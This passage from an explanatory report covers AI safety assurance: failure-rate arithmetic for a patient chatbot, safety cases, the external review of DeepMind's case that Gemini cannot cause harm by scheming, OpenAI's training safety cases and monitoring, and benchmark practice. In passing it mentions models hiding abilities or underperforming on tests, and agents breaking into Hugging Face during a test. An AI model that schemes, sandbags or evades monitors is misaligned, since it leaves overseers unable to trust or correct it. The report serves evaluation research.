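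P(harm) = P(wrong advice) × P(check misses it, given wrong advice)

The earlier example had 60 missed emergencies a month before any second check. If the second check misses 10% of those errors, 6 emergencies a month are still missed. But if the second check is another copy of the same model, told to review the answer, it may also mistake the symptoms for indigestion. If it misses 80% of the errors, 48 emergencies a month are still missed, although the check might do very well in a test on other mistakes.

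Engineers call it a common mode failure when two parts fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues warn that two different models trained on the same data may share weaknesses, and that using an adapted copy of a model to guard another copy raises the same concern.

The health service should therefore choose controls with different weaknesses. A fixed rule that forwards any mention of chest pain to a nurse does not rely on the model's judgement, but both the rule and the model fail if the patient never mentions the pain. A few fixed questions about chest pain, breathing and heavy bleeding before the chat begins would catch some of those patients. People in a hurry may tap through the questions, so a nurse could also ring back patients who are old or live alone. The nurse may be off duty at night, but an ambulance number kept on the screen would still be available.

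The service would record each hazard in a hazard log, with its controls and the person responsible for each action. Some risk will remain, and a named "risk owner" has to accept it or pay for more protection, as Feakins and colleagues describe. Under British regulation, risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner can stop adding measures when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety.

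### How many clean trials are enough

The analysis tells the service which failures to look for, but not how often they happen. Suppose it tests the chatbot n times and finds no harmful answer. Let p be the true chance of a harmful answer in one conversation. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A large p would make a clean record unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

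(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.1%, or 100 in 100,000 conversations. One harmful answer in those trials would raise that upper bound to about 0.16%.

Those 100 harmful answers could all go to patients with emergencies. If 2% of enquiries are emergencies, 3,000 typical conversations include only about 60 of them. Even if none of those 60 is missed, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, or 100 of the 2,000 emergencies in 100,000 conversations. The service would learn much more by testing mainly on emergencies and reporting that result separately.

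Repeating the same cases adds less evidence about new patients than the number of answers suggests, because a model that gets a case right once will probably get it right again. Suppose a model in the test by Kopka and colleagues had made no errors in its 450 answers, ten for each of 45 cases. Treating all the answers as independent would give an upper bound on its error rate of 3/450, or 0.7%. Counting only the 45 cases would give a bound between 6% and 7%.

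McDermid and colleagues say that targets in downstream safety might be at most one unsafe failure per million operations or hours. To support a target of one in a million by testing alone, the service would need about 3 million trials without an unsafe failure. If a doctor spent one minute checking each answer, that would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. Each change to the model could also make earlier results out of date.

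Layers of protection seem to make it possible to show a very low failure rate with fewer trials. If the chatbot fails once in 1,000 conversations and a separate check misses one in 1,000 of those failures, the combined rate is one in a million. Testing each part 3,000 times without a failure would support that rate with about 90% confidence. Industrial standards set requirements for protective functions in a similar way. In the safety integrity levels that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a level 3 function fails between 0.01% and 0.1% of the times it is needed.

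The service has to test the check on the chatbot's real errors, which are rare. At one error per 1,000 conversations, collecting 3,000 would again take 3 million conversations. The service could write artificial errors instead, but a check that catches those may still fail in the same cases as the chatbot. It is impractical to rule this out by testing alone, so the service also needs an engineering reason to believe that the chatbot and the check fail differently.

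### When the same answer is safe for one patient and not another

The arithmetic also holds only if raters can recognise a harmful answer. "Rest and call back if it gets worse" may be good advice for a patient whose family is in the next room but dangerous for one who lives alone without a phone, so a rater who sees only the question and the answer cannot tell whether the advice is safe.

*Safe for Whom?* measured how much the safety of a model's answer depends on who is asking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 48 questions about health and money that anyone might ask, based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as a chronic illness, debt and little social support. OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of each answer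 from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a particular user's profile.

| User's vulnerability | Typical score without the profile | Typical score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 (safe to very safe) |
| Medium, health questions | 5 (safe) | 4 (moderately safe) |
| High | 5 (safe) | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

Both ratings used the same answers. The two-point drop for highly vulnerable users appeared with all three models and in both subjects. For users of medium vulnerability, the scores for financial advice barely changed.

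Giving the chatbot facts about the user only partly closed this gap. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five such facts to each question and collected new answers. They chose the facts in two ways, by what professionals considered most relevant and by what 100 regular users of language models per topic said they would be most likely to mention. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a rater who did not see the user's profile. The choice of facts made no significant difference, partly because the two lists were similar. In health, an average of 4.5 of the top five facts were the same.

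The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings, and a profile that lists illness, debt and isolation may prompt a model to lower its score even when the advice is sound. Each theme had only three profiles at each level of vulnerability, and each test covered a single question and answer, so the chatbot could not ask the patient anything. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because the same advice carries more risk for a person with less help available.

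Raters who know nothing about the health service's patients could therefore approve answers that would harm some patients. The service should assess how safe each answer would be for several kinds of patient, including the frailest it expects to serve, and report the results for each group. It also has to find out what its patients type when they are ill and frightened, which only trials with real users can show.

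## The case for a written safety argument that joins both kinds of evidence

Suppose the health service now has its chatbot's score on written cases, a red-teaming report and the records of a trial with real patients. None of these results settles whether the service should open the chatbot to the public. A third group of researchers, many of them safety engineers, wants someone to write down the reasoning from the results to the decision so that other people can challenge it. In their view, neither a capability score nor an application test proves anything about safety until someone makes an argument for what it proves.

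This kind of written argument is called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal did not cover firms that build products on these models, but a health service can use the same form.

### The parts of a safety case

Many recent AI safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular thing. Evidence is a test result or other record that establishes facts. An argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence. For example, "the chatbot recognised 99% of emergencies in written test cases" is evidence, and "few patients with an emergency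 will stay at home" is a claim. The argument has to explain why results on written cases are a good guide to what real patients will do.

A safety case also needs to state its context. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how engineers draw a boundary around the system, usually enclosing what the designer controls, and name the conditions in which the claim should hold. A boundary that is too narrow leaves some of the risks the designer is responsible for unaddressed, while one that is too wide makes the designer answer for risks they cannot influence. For the chatbot, the boundary should include the nurse who rings patients back but not the ambulance's travel time.

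Assumptions are statements the author relies on but does not prove in the case, for example that the provider will not change the model without notice.

### A short case for the patient chatbot

These figures are invented and continue the earlier example, in which 2,000 of 100,000 monthly enquiries come from people with a true emergency. The context is that adults write in English about new symptoms, and a nurse rings back everyone over 65. The claim is that at most 30 people with an emergency stay at home each month after using the chatbot. The service's risk owner has accepted that limit.

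| Evidence | What it supports | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability result: the chatbot missed 10 of 1,000 emergencies written up by physicians | The chatbot misses 1% of emergencies that patients describe fully | The written cases resemble real emergencies, and the model is the one the service tested |
| Red-team result: testers found slang for chest pain that got past the rule for forwarding it to a nurse; after a repair, a second team found no other gap | No common way of describing an emergency defeats both the chatbot and the rule | The testers' wording was as varied as patients' wording |
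| Field result: 4% of patients with an emergency left out the decisive symptom, the chatbot missed half of those, and the nurse's calls caught half of all errors | Real conversations add errors that the written cases lack, and the nurse halves the total | Later users resemble the people in the trial, and nurses stay as careful after it ends |

The argument then combines the capability and field results. Before the nurse's calls, the expected number of missed emergencies is

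2,000 × (0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.5) ≈ 59

The first product covers patients who describe their symptoms fully, and the second covers those who leave out the decisive symptom. Based on the capability result alone, we would have expected 20 missed emergencies, well under the limit even without a nurse. Including the field result roughly triples that number, and the nurse's calls bring it down to just under 30.

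The red-team result addresses the doubt that the 1% average hides a group of patients whom the chatbot nearly always fails. It does not appear in the sum because a search for failures does not produce a rate.

This case has what engineers call a defeater, a reason to doubt a step in the argument. The claim is about people who stay at home, but the sum counts only those who received wrong advice. If 1% of the roughly 1,940 people who receive correct advice ignore it, about 79 people stay at home before the nurse's calls and 39 after them, even if the calls work equally well for this group. The claim would then be false even though every test result was correct.

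### Who argues for which part

The health service didn't train the model, so it cannot supply all the evidence. McDermid and colleagues propose a modular safety case that divides the work into four linked arguments. The top one is an ethics argument, which treats safety as one principle alongside others such as fairness, privacy and transparency. The system argument beneath it covers the whole arrangement in which people use the model, which may be a machine such as a self-driving car or a procedure such as sentencing.

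Two arguments about models support the system argument. The purpose-specific argument covers a model trained and tested for one job, such as spotting pedestrians. The general-purpose argument covers risks tied to particular capabilities and the guardrails against them, and its evidence comes mainly from capability tests and red-teaming. The results that developers gather before release would therefore support one part of the health service's case.

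The chatbot's developer might show in the general-purpose argument how reliably the model follows instructions. If the chatbot looks up the service's medical guidelines before it answers, McDermid and colleagues would justify that step in the purpose-specific argument. The nurse and the forwarding rule belong in the system argument. In the ethics argument, the service might have to defend using a chatbot that misses few emergencies overall but many among people whose first language is not English.

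A bank and a hospital could reuse the same general-purpose argument, which would save a lot of work. But the whole case could still have a gap even if each argument is sound on its own, because one may not establish what another relies on. For example, a developer may have shown that its model follows instructions in ordinary use, while the health service needs it to ask about chest pain even in a long, confused conversation.

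### Templates for arguments that recur

Developers can draw on existing arguments when they write a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists sixteen and ranks them by how soon someone could make them, how much confidence they could give at best, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None received the top score on all three criteria. The highest-ranked arguments included monitoring a system and having it reason in a form that people can inspect.

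In January 2026 Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, published a broader set of templates. They distinguish a template, which is a blueprint for a whole case, from a pattern, which is a reusable piece of reasoning for a problem that keeps coming up. Their four patterns deal with:

- abilities that developers discover only by testing a finished model
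- comparison with an existing system when nobody has an agreed right answer
- a new justification after the model changes
- acceptance of a risk against a threshold

They also classify the parts of a case. Claims may concern a capability or a constraint, for instance, and evidence includes test results, expert judgement, formal proofs and field data. The categories overlap on purpose, since one piece of reasoning can belong to several. Lee and colleagues tried the approach on an AI system that a government uses to evaluate tenders.

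The comparison pattern would suit the health service, which could argue that the chatbot misses no more emergencies than the telephone line it relieves. But as Lee and colleagues point out, nobody may ever have certified the existing system. The service would have to measure how many emergencies the telephone line misses too, with the template serving only as a reminder.

### What six reviewers found in DeepMind's case

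A published case from Google DeepMind gave outsiders a chance to try the method on a leading model. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Let H mean that the model causes severe harm in this way, S that it matches the best humans at stealth, and A that it has enough awareness of its own situation. The argument was

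If H, then S and A.
Not S, or not A.
Therefore, not H.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the dispute is about the premises and the meaning of the terms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined both. The reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers relied on public documents.

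Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, worked out four ways the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

Many of the faults the reviewers found concerned missing context. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the "model" included its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" might have meant use by a few teams or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search and Android. The reviewers also did not know whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or written it only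 as research.

The case also had no expiry condition. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so Google DeepMind was working to improve an ability that the case relied on the model lacking. Barrett and colleagues wanted the company to state which observations would invalidate the case.

To support the first premise, Google DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers replied by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion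 threshold, but the CrowdStrike failure exceeds it and shows that one change can do severe harm under ordinary oversight without stealth. Google DeepMind could answer that a saboteur, unlike a careless employee, has to hide an intention, but it would then need evidence of how much stealth that takes.

For the second premise, the reviewers judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

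One counter-case is against relying on human oversight, and another is against using evaluations to prove that an ability is absent. The third is that no kind of product testing can by itself justify deploying a system capable of severe harm, because a test describes the product at one moment. For example, the patient chatbot could pass every test on Thursday and become unsafe on Friday because an employee rewrote its instructions and no rule required a new test. The developer therefore also needs process assurance, which is evidence that it builds and changes the system carefully, and organisational assurance, which is evidence that the company is run in a way that keeps the system safe. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require more than product tests, and Feakins and colleagues made a similar point about aircraft.

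The review was not neutral, because the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They also applied the standard for a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they used. Some of the missing analysis may exist inside Google DeepMind. Even so, anyone can check whether the case defines "severe harm". The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit, and they could attack its first premise only because the company had written it down.

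### OpenAI brings safety cases into training

The agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, so a safety case written just before a model's release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

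The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists the safeguards as training for good behaviour, containment and monitoring, and says the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. Several senior managers would review each case, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the case in their performance reviews.

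These operational rules are the kind of process and organisational assurance that Barrett and colleagues found missing from Google DeepMind's case. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. The doubt is reasonable because a developer can carry out every listed measure without arguing that together they keep the risk below a stated limit.

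OpenAI has since built the idea into its operations. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* on 12 November that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A system called Control Room can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Six days later, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. Approval shows only that someone accepted the argument, so an approved safety case may still be weak.

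OpenAI also wants other companies to adopt part of this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require developers to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal would tie capability tests to safeguards but leaves open who would enforce the standards.

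### When the author wants a yes

A company that writes its own safety case usually wants to go ahead, and its staff may look for evidence that supports the case and stop when they have enough. Barrett and colleagues recommend counter-cases for this reason, and want reviewers to form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's. OpenAI asks for written dissents in its guidelines.

OpenAI also gave four outside organisations a role in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Transluce, another of the organisations, will see safety case documents.

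The assessors' access has limits. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if employees who are not on an approved list contact the assessors, OpenAI has to be brought in before any substantive conversation. A critic of the programme said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. With this access, assessors can test the claims OpenAI wrote down but will find it harder to discover a risk it left out.

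### How sure can anyone be

Reviewers can express the strength of a piece of evidence as a ratio:

P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

Suppose a model without a dangerous ability fails a test for it 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure is 19 times as likely from a model that lacks the ability, which is strong evidence that the ability is absent. If a model with the ability would fail half the time, perhaps because it was hiding what it could do, the ratio is only 1.9. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the failure rate of models with the ability, which often nobody has measured.

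Barrett and colleagues reported their conclusions in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They did this because they considered the probabilities too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence this way found the exercise useful, but not its outputs.

Some of the uncertainty in the chatbot's case can be calculated. The chatbot missed 10 of 1,000 written emergencies, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 1.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate about 36 people a month would stay at home after the nurse's calls, which is over the limit. The service needs more test cases or a better control before it can make its claim with 95% confidence.

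No similar calculation covers the assumption that later users will resemble the people in the trial. If the service is 90% sure of each of three assumptions, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how the assumptions are related, and the 90% is itself a guess. A sensible compromise is to give numbers for what somebody has counted, use words for the rest, and name the weakest part of the argument, as Barrett and colleagues want developers to do.

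### Cases that change with the model

The review of Google DeepMind's case took three months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a three-month review that began with the first release would have ended after the second. The health service has a similar problem, since its provider may update the model without notice.

Lee and colleagues propose safety cases that developers update continuously. One program, the builder, would add new results from tests and monitoring to the safety case. A government body or accredited third party would use a second program, the validator, to check the evidence, and a registry would store the approved versions. If the chatbot's provider changed the model, the 1% figure would no longer be valid until the service had repeated the test on the 1,000 written cases. Regular audits of the nurse's calls would keep the field figures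 current.

Updates like these refresh the evidence but leave the reasoning unchanged. If a new version of the model started recommending doses of medicine, it might still miss 1% of emergencies but create a hazard that no figure in the case measures. So somebody has to reread the whole argument when the model gains a new ability.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could verify and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Long similarly argues that safety engineers run into unsolved scientific problems as soon as they apply their methods to advanced AI.

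This objection is much stronger against Google DeepMind's claim than against the health service's. A physician can usually tell afterwards whether a patient needed an ambulance, so the service can find out if its 1% figure is wrong and correct it. Google DeepMind has no comparable way to learn that a model is stealthier than it appeared in the tests. A written argument at least makes that missing evidence easy to see.

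## What automated test scores show about ability

Much of the evidence in a safety case for AI comes from automated tests of what a model can do. Suppose the biosecurity official has a test with 200 descriptions of failed laboratory procedures, and the model correctly identifies what went wrong in 60% of them. The official has to infer from this score that the model can diagnose failed procedures, including ones that aren't in the test. The official then has to infer from this ability that someone with the model's help would get further with a pathogen than someone without it.

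Two government documents from 2026 describe how to run such tests, and both deal mainly with the first inference. In January NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices, for public comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark that fits the tester's aim, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The *Best Practice* guide, published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft. The network joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guide is for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. It does not cover how to interpret results, so a tester could follow every step and still not know what a score of 60% means.

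### From an ability to a set of questions

The tester defines the ability before seeing any results. "Knowledge of biology" is too vague to decide which questions belong in the test, whereas "finds the fault in a failed cell culture from a written description" is specific enough. If the ability has several parts, the network recommends measuring them separately. If a question includes a photograph of a culture dish, the model has to both read the image and diagnose the fault, so a wrong answer doesn't show which it failed at.

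Most testers then look through public benchmarks. The network advises them to read some of the questions themselves and to note whether each benchmark measures the ability directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome that matters. An exam on cell biology is only related to laboratory troubleshooting, so the official would need a threat model and specialists to justify using it. Construct validity (whether a test measures what it is said to measure) depends in practice on this relationship, and adding more exam questions would not improve it.

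The format of the questions also affects what a score means. Suppose each question has four options, and the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.60

which gives k ≈ 0.47, so the model knows fewer than half of the answers. Open questions make lucky guesses much rarer but are harder to grade. The network warns that the wish to automate grading can push testers towards abilities that a machine can score easily. Carro and colleagues describe a related mistake, which is to confuse the criterion (what makes an answer good) with the metric (the number that stands for it). A tester who treats "matches the answer key" as the definition of a good diagnosis will no longer ask whether the key captures one.

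If no existing benchmark fits, testers have to write their own questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends questions that resemble the real task, such as clinicians' patient summaries for a medical documentation tool. Testers can have a model produce variations on a small set of good questions, but they should check the variations with experts and against records of real use.

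The tester also needs a baseline. If trained laboratory staff score 50% on the official's test, a model that scores 60% may be a capable adviser. If the staff score 95%, the same model probably makes many mistakes that they would catch.

### Bringing out the model's ability without inflating the score

The protocol sets out the test questions, the wording of the prompts, the model's settings and how the answers are graded. The network considers it best practice to write down and approve the planned experiments before getting access to the model. To compare models, testers should grade them all the same way. They may still give each model a different prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another.

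Finding a suitable prompt is part of elicitation. Testers read early answers, see where the model misunderstood the task, and rewrite the instructions. They may also change the answer format, have another model search for better prompts, or raise the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. The network wants testers to record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

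A test understates a model's ability if it does too little to elicit it. Suppose the model refuses 40 of the 200 questions and gets 60% of the other 160 right. It scores 96 out of 200, or 48%, but the 12-point difference may have nothing to do with its knowledge of biology. A provider may also run the model in a compressed form that performs worse. To catch this, the network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores.

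Tuning the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score inflates the score. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on a 200-question test, and the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly with any of them. If the scores differ only by luck, the best of the 20 will be between 66% and 67% on average. On new questions, the same prompt would score about 60%.

The network's remedy is to split the questions into three separate sets:

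- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 questions, for a first look at how the model behaves
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the tester uses only for the final score

These shares are rules of thumb, since having enough questions in the tuning set matters most. On a small benchmark, they can make the final score much less precise. If the official keeps a quarter of the 200 questions, or 50, for the final score, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 if all 200 were used.

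Splitting the questions prevents only the inflated score. It does not show that the tester has elicited enough.

### Best performance and typical performance

The official needs an estimate of the model's best performance, while the health service needs an estimate of its chatbot's typical performance. These estimates need different protocols, but the network calls both "elicitation", meaning bringing out the level of performance that matters for the question.

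| Part of the protocol | Best performance of the model | Typical performance of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The best ones from the tuning set | Messages like those patients write |
| Reasoning effort | The setting that gives the best results | The setting the chatbot uses |
| Safeguards | Off or bypassed, with the method on record | On |
| Tools and instructions | Whatever the assumed attacker could add | The same as in the product |
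| Attempts | Several, with credit for the best | Several, with the average and the worst results reported |

The last row can change the score a lot. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and makes five independent attempts at each.

| What counts as success on a question | Expected score |
|---|---|
| At least one of five answers is right | 99% |
| Most of the five answers are right | 68% |
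| Each answer counts separately | 60% |
| All five answers are right | 8% |

All four scores describe the same model. The 99% would matter to the official if the attacker could recognise the right answer among five, for example by testing each one with little effort. An attacker who cannot tell which answer is right would have a success rate closer to 60%. The health service should also look at the 8%, because a chatbot that gives good advice to four patients out of five may still send the fifth home while they are having a heart attack.

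### Grading the answers and reading the records

The network recommends starting with a small run to catch mistakes before paying for a full one. Testers should keep every question and answer, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and the version of the test code. Answers can vary between runs even with a setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers batch requests.

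A program can grade multiple-choice answers against a key. Free text is harder to grade because two correct diagnoses may share few words. Testers therefore often use a second language model as a judge and give it a rubric, a list of what an answer must contain for each score. Carro and colleagues advise against a judge from the same family as the model under test, since models tend to give their own output higher scores. The network also wants testers to compare the judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample.

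An automated judge's mistakes may not cancel out. Suppose the judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 61%, which is close to its true accuracy. But a model that is right 20% of the time scores 27%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86.5%, so the judge makes weak models look better and strong ones look worse. If people also grade some of the answers, testers can estimate this error and correct the score. They should do this for each model, because the judge may accept more wrong answers from a model that writes more persuasively.

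Some problems show up only when someone reads the answers. A model may have misunderstood the instructions, used the wrong format or given a vague reply that was really a refusal. It may also have found the answers online, which is a larger problem in tests where it can use tools. If the model writes that it seems to be in a test, the tester should report that, but a model may also notice a test without mentioning it. When there are too many records to read, a language model can scan them, and people then need to check a sample of its findings.

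*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by ISED's Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends that testers publish the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. They should withhold dangerous content and working jailbreaks, and instead describe how they built and checked the questions. The official's test would probably fall under this exception. Outsiders would then be unable to look for faulty questions, so a trusted institution with access to the full set should do it.

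### How much of a score is chance

The official's 200 questions are a sample of all the similar questions someone could have asked. For a score p on n questions, the usual approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.60 and n = 200, the standard error is about 0.035 and the margin about 0.068, so the interval runs from about 53% to 67%. To halve the margin, the tester would need four times as many questions.

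ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right, a score with an interval of 74% to 89%. If another model gets 87, the intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. But overlap is only a rough guide when both models answer the same questions. Suppose one model gets 120 of 200 right and another gets 132. If the second model got right everything the first did and 12 more, the result would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If it got 42 right that the first missed, but missed 30 that the first got right, a gap of at least 12 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. The scores are the same in both cases, so the tester has to compare the models question by question.

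As the example of the 45 patient cases showed, asking every question several times removes only some of the uncertainty. The variance of the average score is

B/n + W/(n × k)

where B is how much the chance of success varies between questions, W is the average variation between attempts at the same question, and k is the number of attempts at each. If the model always gets 120 questions right and always gets 80 wrong, W is zero, and ten attempts at each question leave the margin at 7 points. If it has a 60% chance on every question, B is zero, and ten attempts reduce the margin to about 2 points.

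These two models would also need different remedies. A health service can block topics on which its chatbot always fails, but it can do little about errors that could occur on any topic. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this point about AI agents and recommends that NIST treat reliability as a measurement goal alongside ability. In more than 500 benchmark runs by Princeton on 14 models, accuracy rose steadily across models released from early 2024 to late 2025, but overall reliability barely improved.

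In a companion report, AI 800-3, NIST proposes a more detailed statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty as well as each model's performance. On results from 22 models and three benchmarks, it often estimated uncertainty more precisely than current methods. It still describes performance on questions like those in the benchmark, so it cannot show that the official chose the right kind of question.

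### When the questions or the answers are faulty

When a benchmark becomes public, its questions may end up in the training data of later models. This is called contamination, and a model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Some authors add a distinctive string of text to a benchmark so that others can detect copies. ISED recommends withholding a large share of the questions because it considers public material generally hard to keep out of training, and because developers can also generate new training questions from the published ones.

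Withheld questions also help to detect contamination. If a model scores 75% on 200 public questions and 60% on 200 equally hard private ones, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 private questions, the margin would be about 15 points and the evidence much weaker. NIST has started a programme that keeps its test data from developers, initially for models that work with both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

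Answer keys can also be wrong. The researchers at Princeton University found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The errors lowered some scores and also distorted a measure of whether agents knew when they were likely to fail, because an agent that was confident and correct looked overconfident if the key marked it wrong. When the researchers used only tasks that someone had verified, this measure improved for almost every agent.

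Faulty answer keys matter most near the top of the scale. If the key marks the correct answer as wrong on 5% of questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model that scores 98% has probably learned some of the key's mistakes. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models, which may happen well below 100%, so the network advises testers of the most advanced models to check for saturation before choosing a benchmark.

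### What governments agreed on and left open

The network's members published their areas of agreement in February 2026 in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which coordinates the network this year. They agreed that testers should state their aim in advance, decide whether to measure best performance or expected use, check the quality of their results and report the uncertainty. They also agreed that tests should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may not work equally well everywhere. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary".

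The members disagreed on whether a test needs a risk model, which, like a threat model, links an ability to a harm. Some pointed out that testers don't always set out to measure risk, for example when they run a public benchmark. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare models, but the official is asking about harm, so this test needs a risk model.

Another open question was what to do first with limited time and money. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French institute INESIA suggests starting from the decision the test will inform and asking which results would change it. If an official would restrict the model whether it scored 40% or 80%, a more precise score is not worth paying for.

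The members agreed that testers should evaluate whole AI systems (called applications earlier) as well as models, but they had not settled on a method. In July, the Singapore AI Safety Institute offered one, recommending that testers access the product as its users do, include its memory, tools, filters and outside services, and isolate the test so that it cannot affect live systems.

The institute also suggests two ways to set a pass mark. One is to compare the system with its previous version, with people or with similar products. The other is to identify unacceptable failures, then repair and retest the system until they stop. The health service needs to retest with new messages of the same kind, because reusing the messages that revealed a failure would repeat the mistake of tuning on the test questions.

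Results are still hard to compare across products because each test fits one setting. The institute also sees a need for better benchmarks in areas such as healthcare and law.

### Low, middling and saturated scores

A low score can support an inability argument. Suppose the official's model had scored 5% while trained staff scored 80%, and the records showed no refusals or misunderstood questions. This would be good evidence that the model cannot reliably diagnose failed procedures with the test's prompts and tools. Poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance by the model would weaken that conclusion, but contamination would not, because it raises scores. The official should also read the ten questions the model answered correctly, in case those answers are the ones an attacker would need.

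A middling score, such as 60%, shows that the model has some of the ability, unless the score is explained by guessing or by test questions in the training data. It does not show that the model is unable to help an attacker or that a product built on it is dependable. Results for individual questions are more useful than the average because they may show, for example, that the model handles contaminated cell cultures well but equipment faults badly. Middling scores are also the best for comparing models, since other models have room to score higher or lower.

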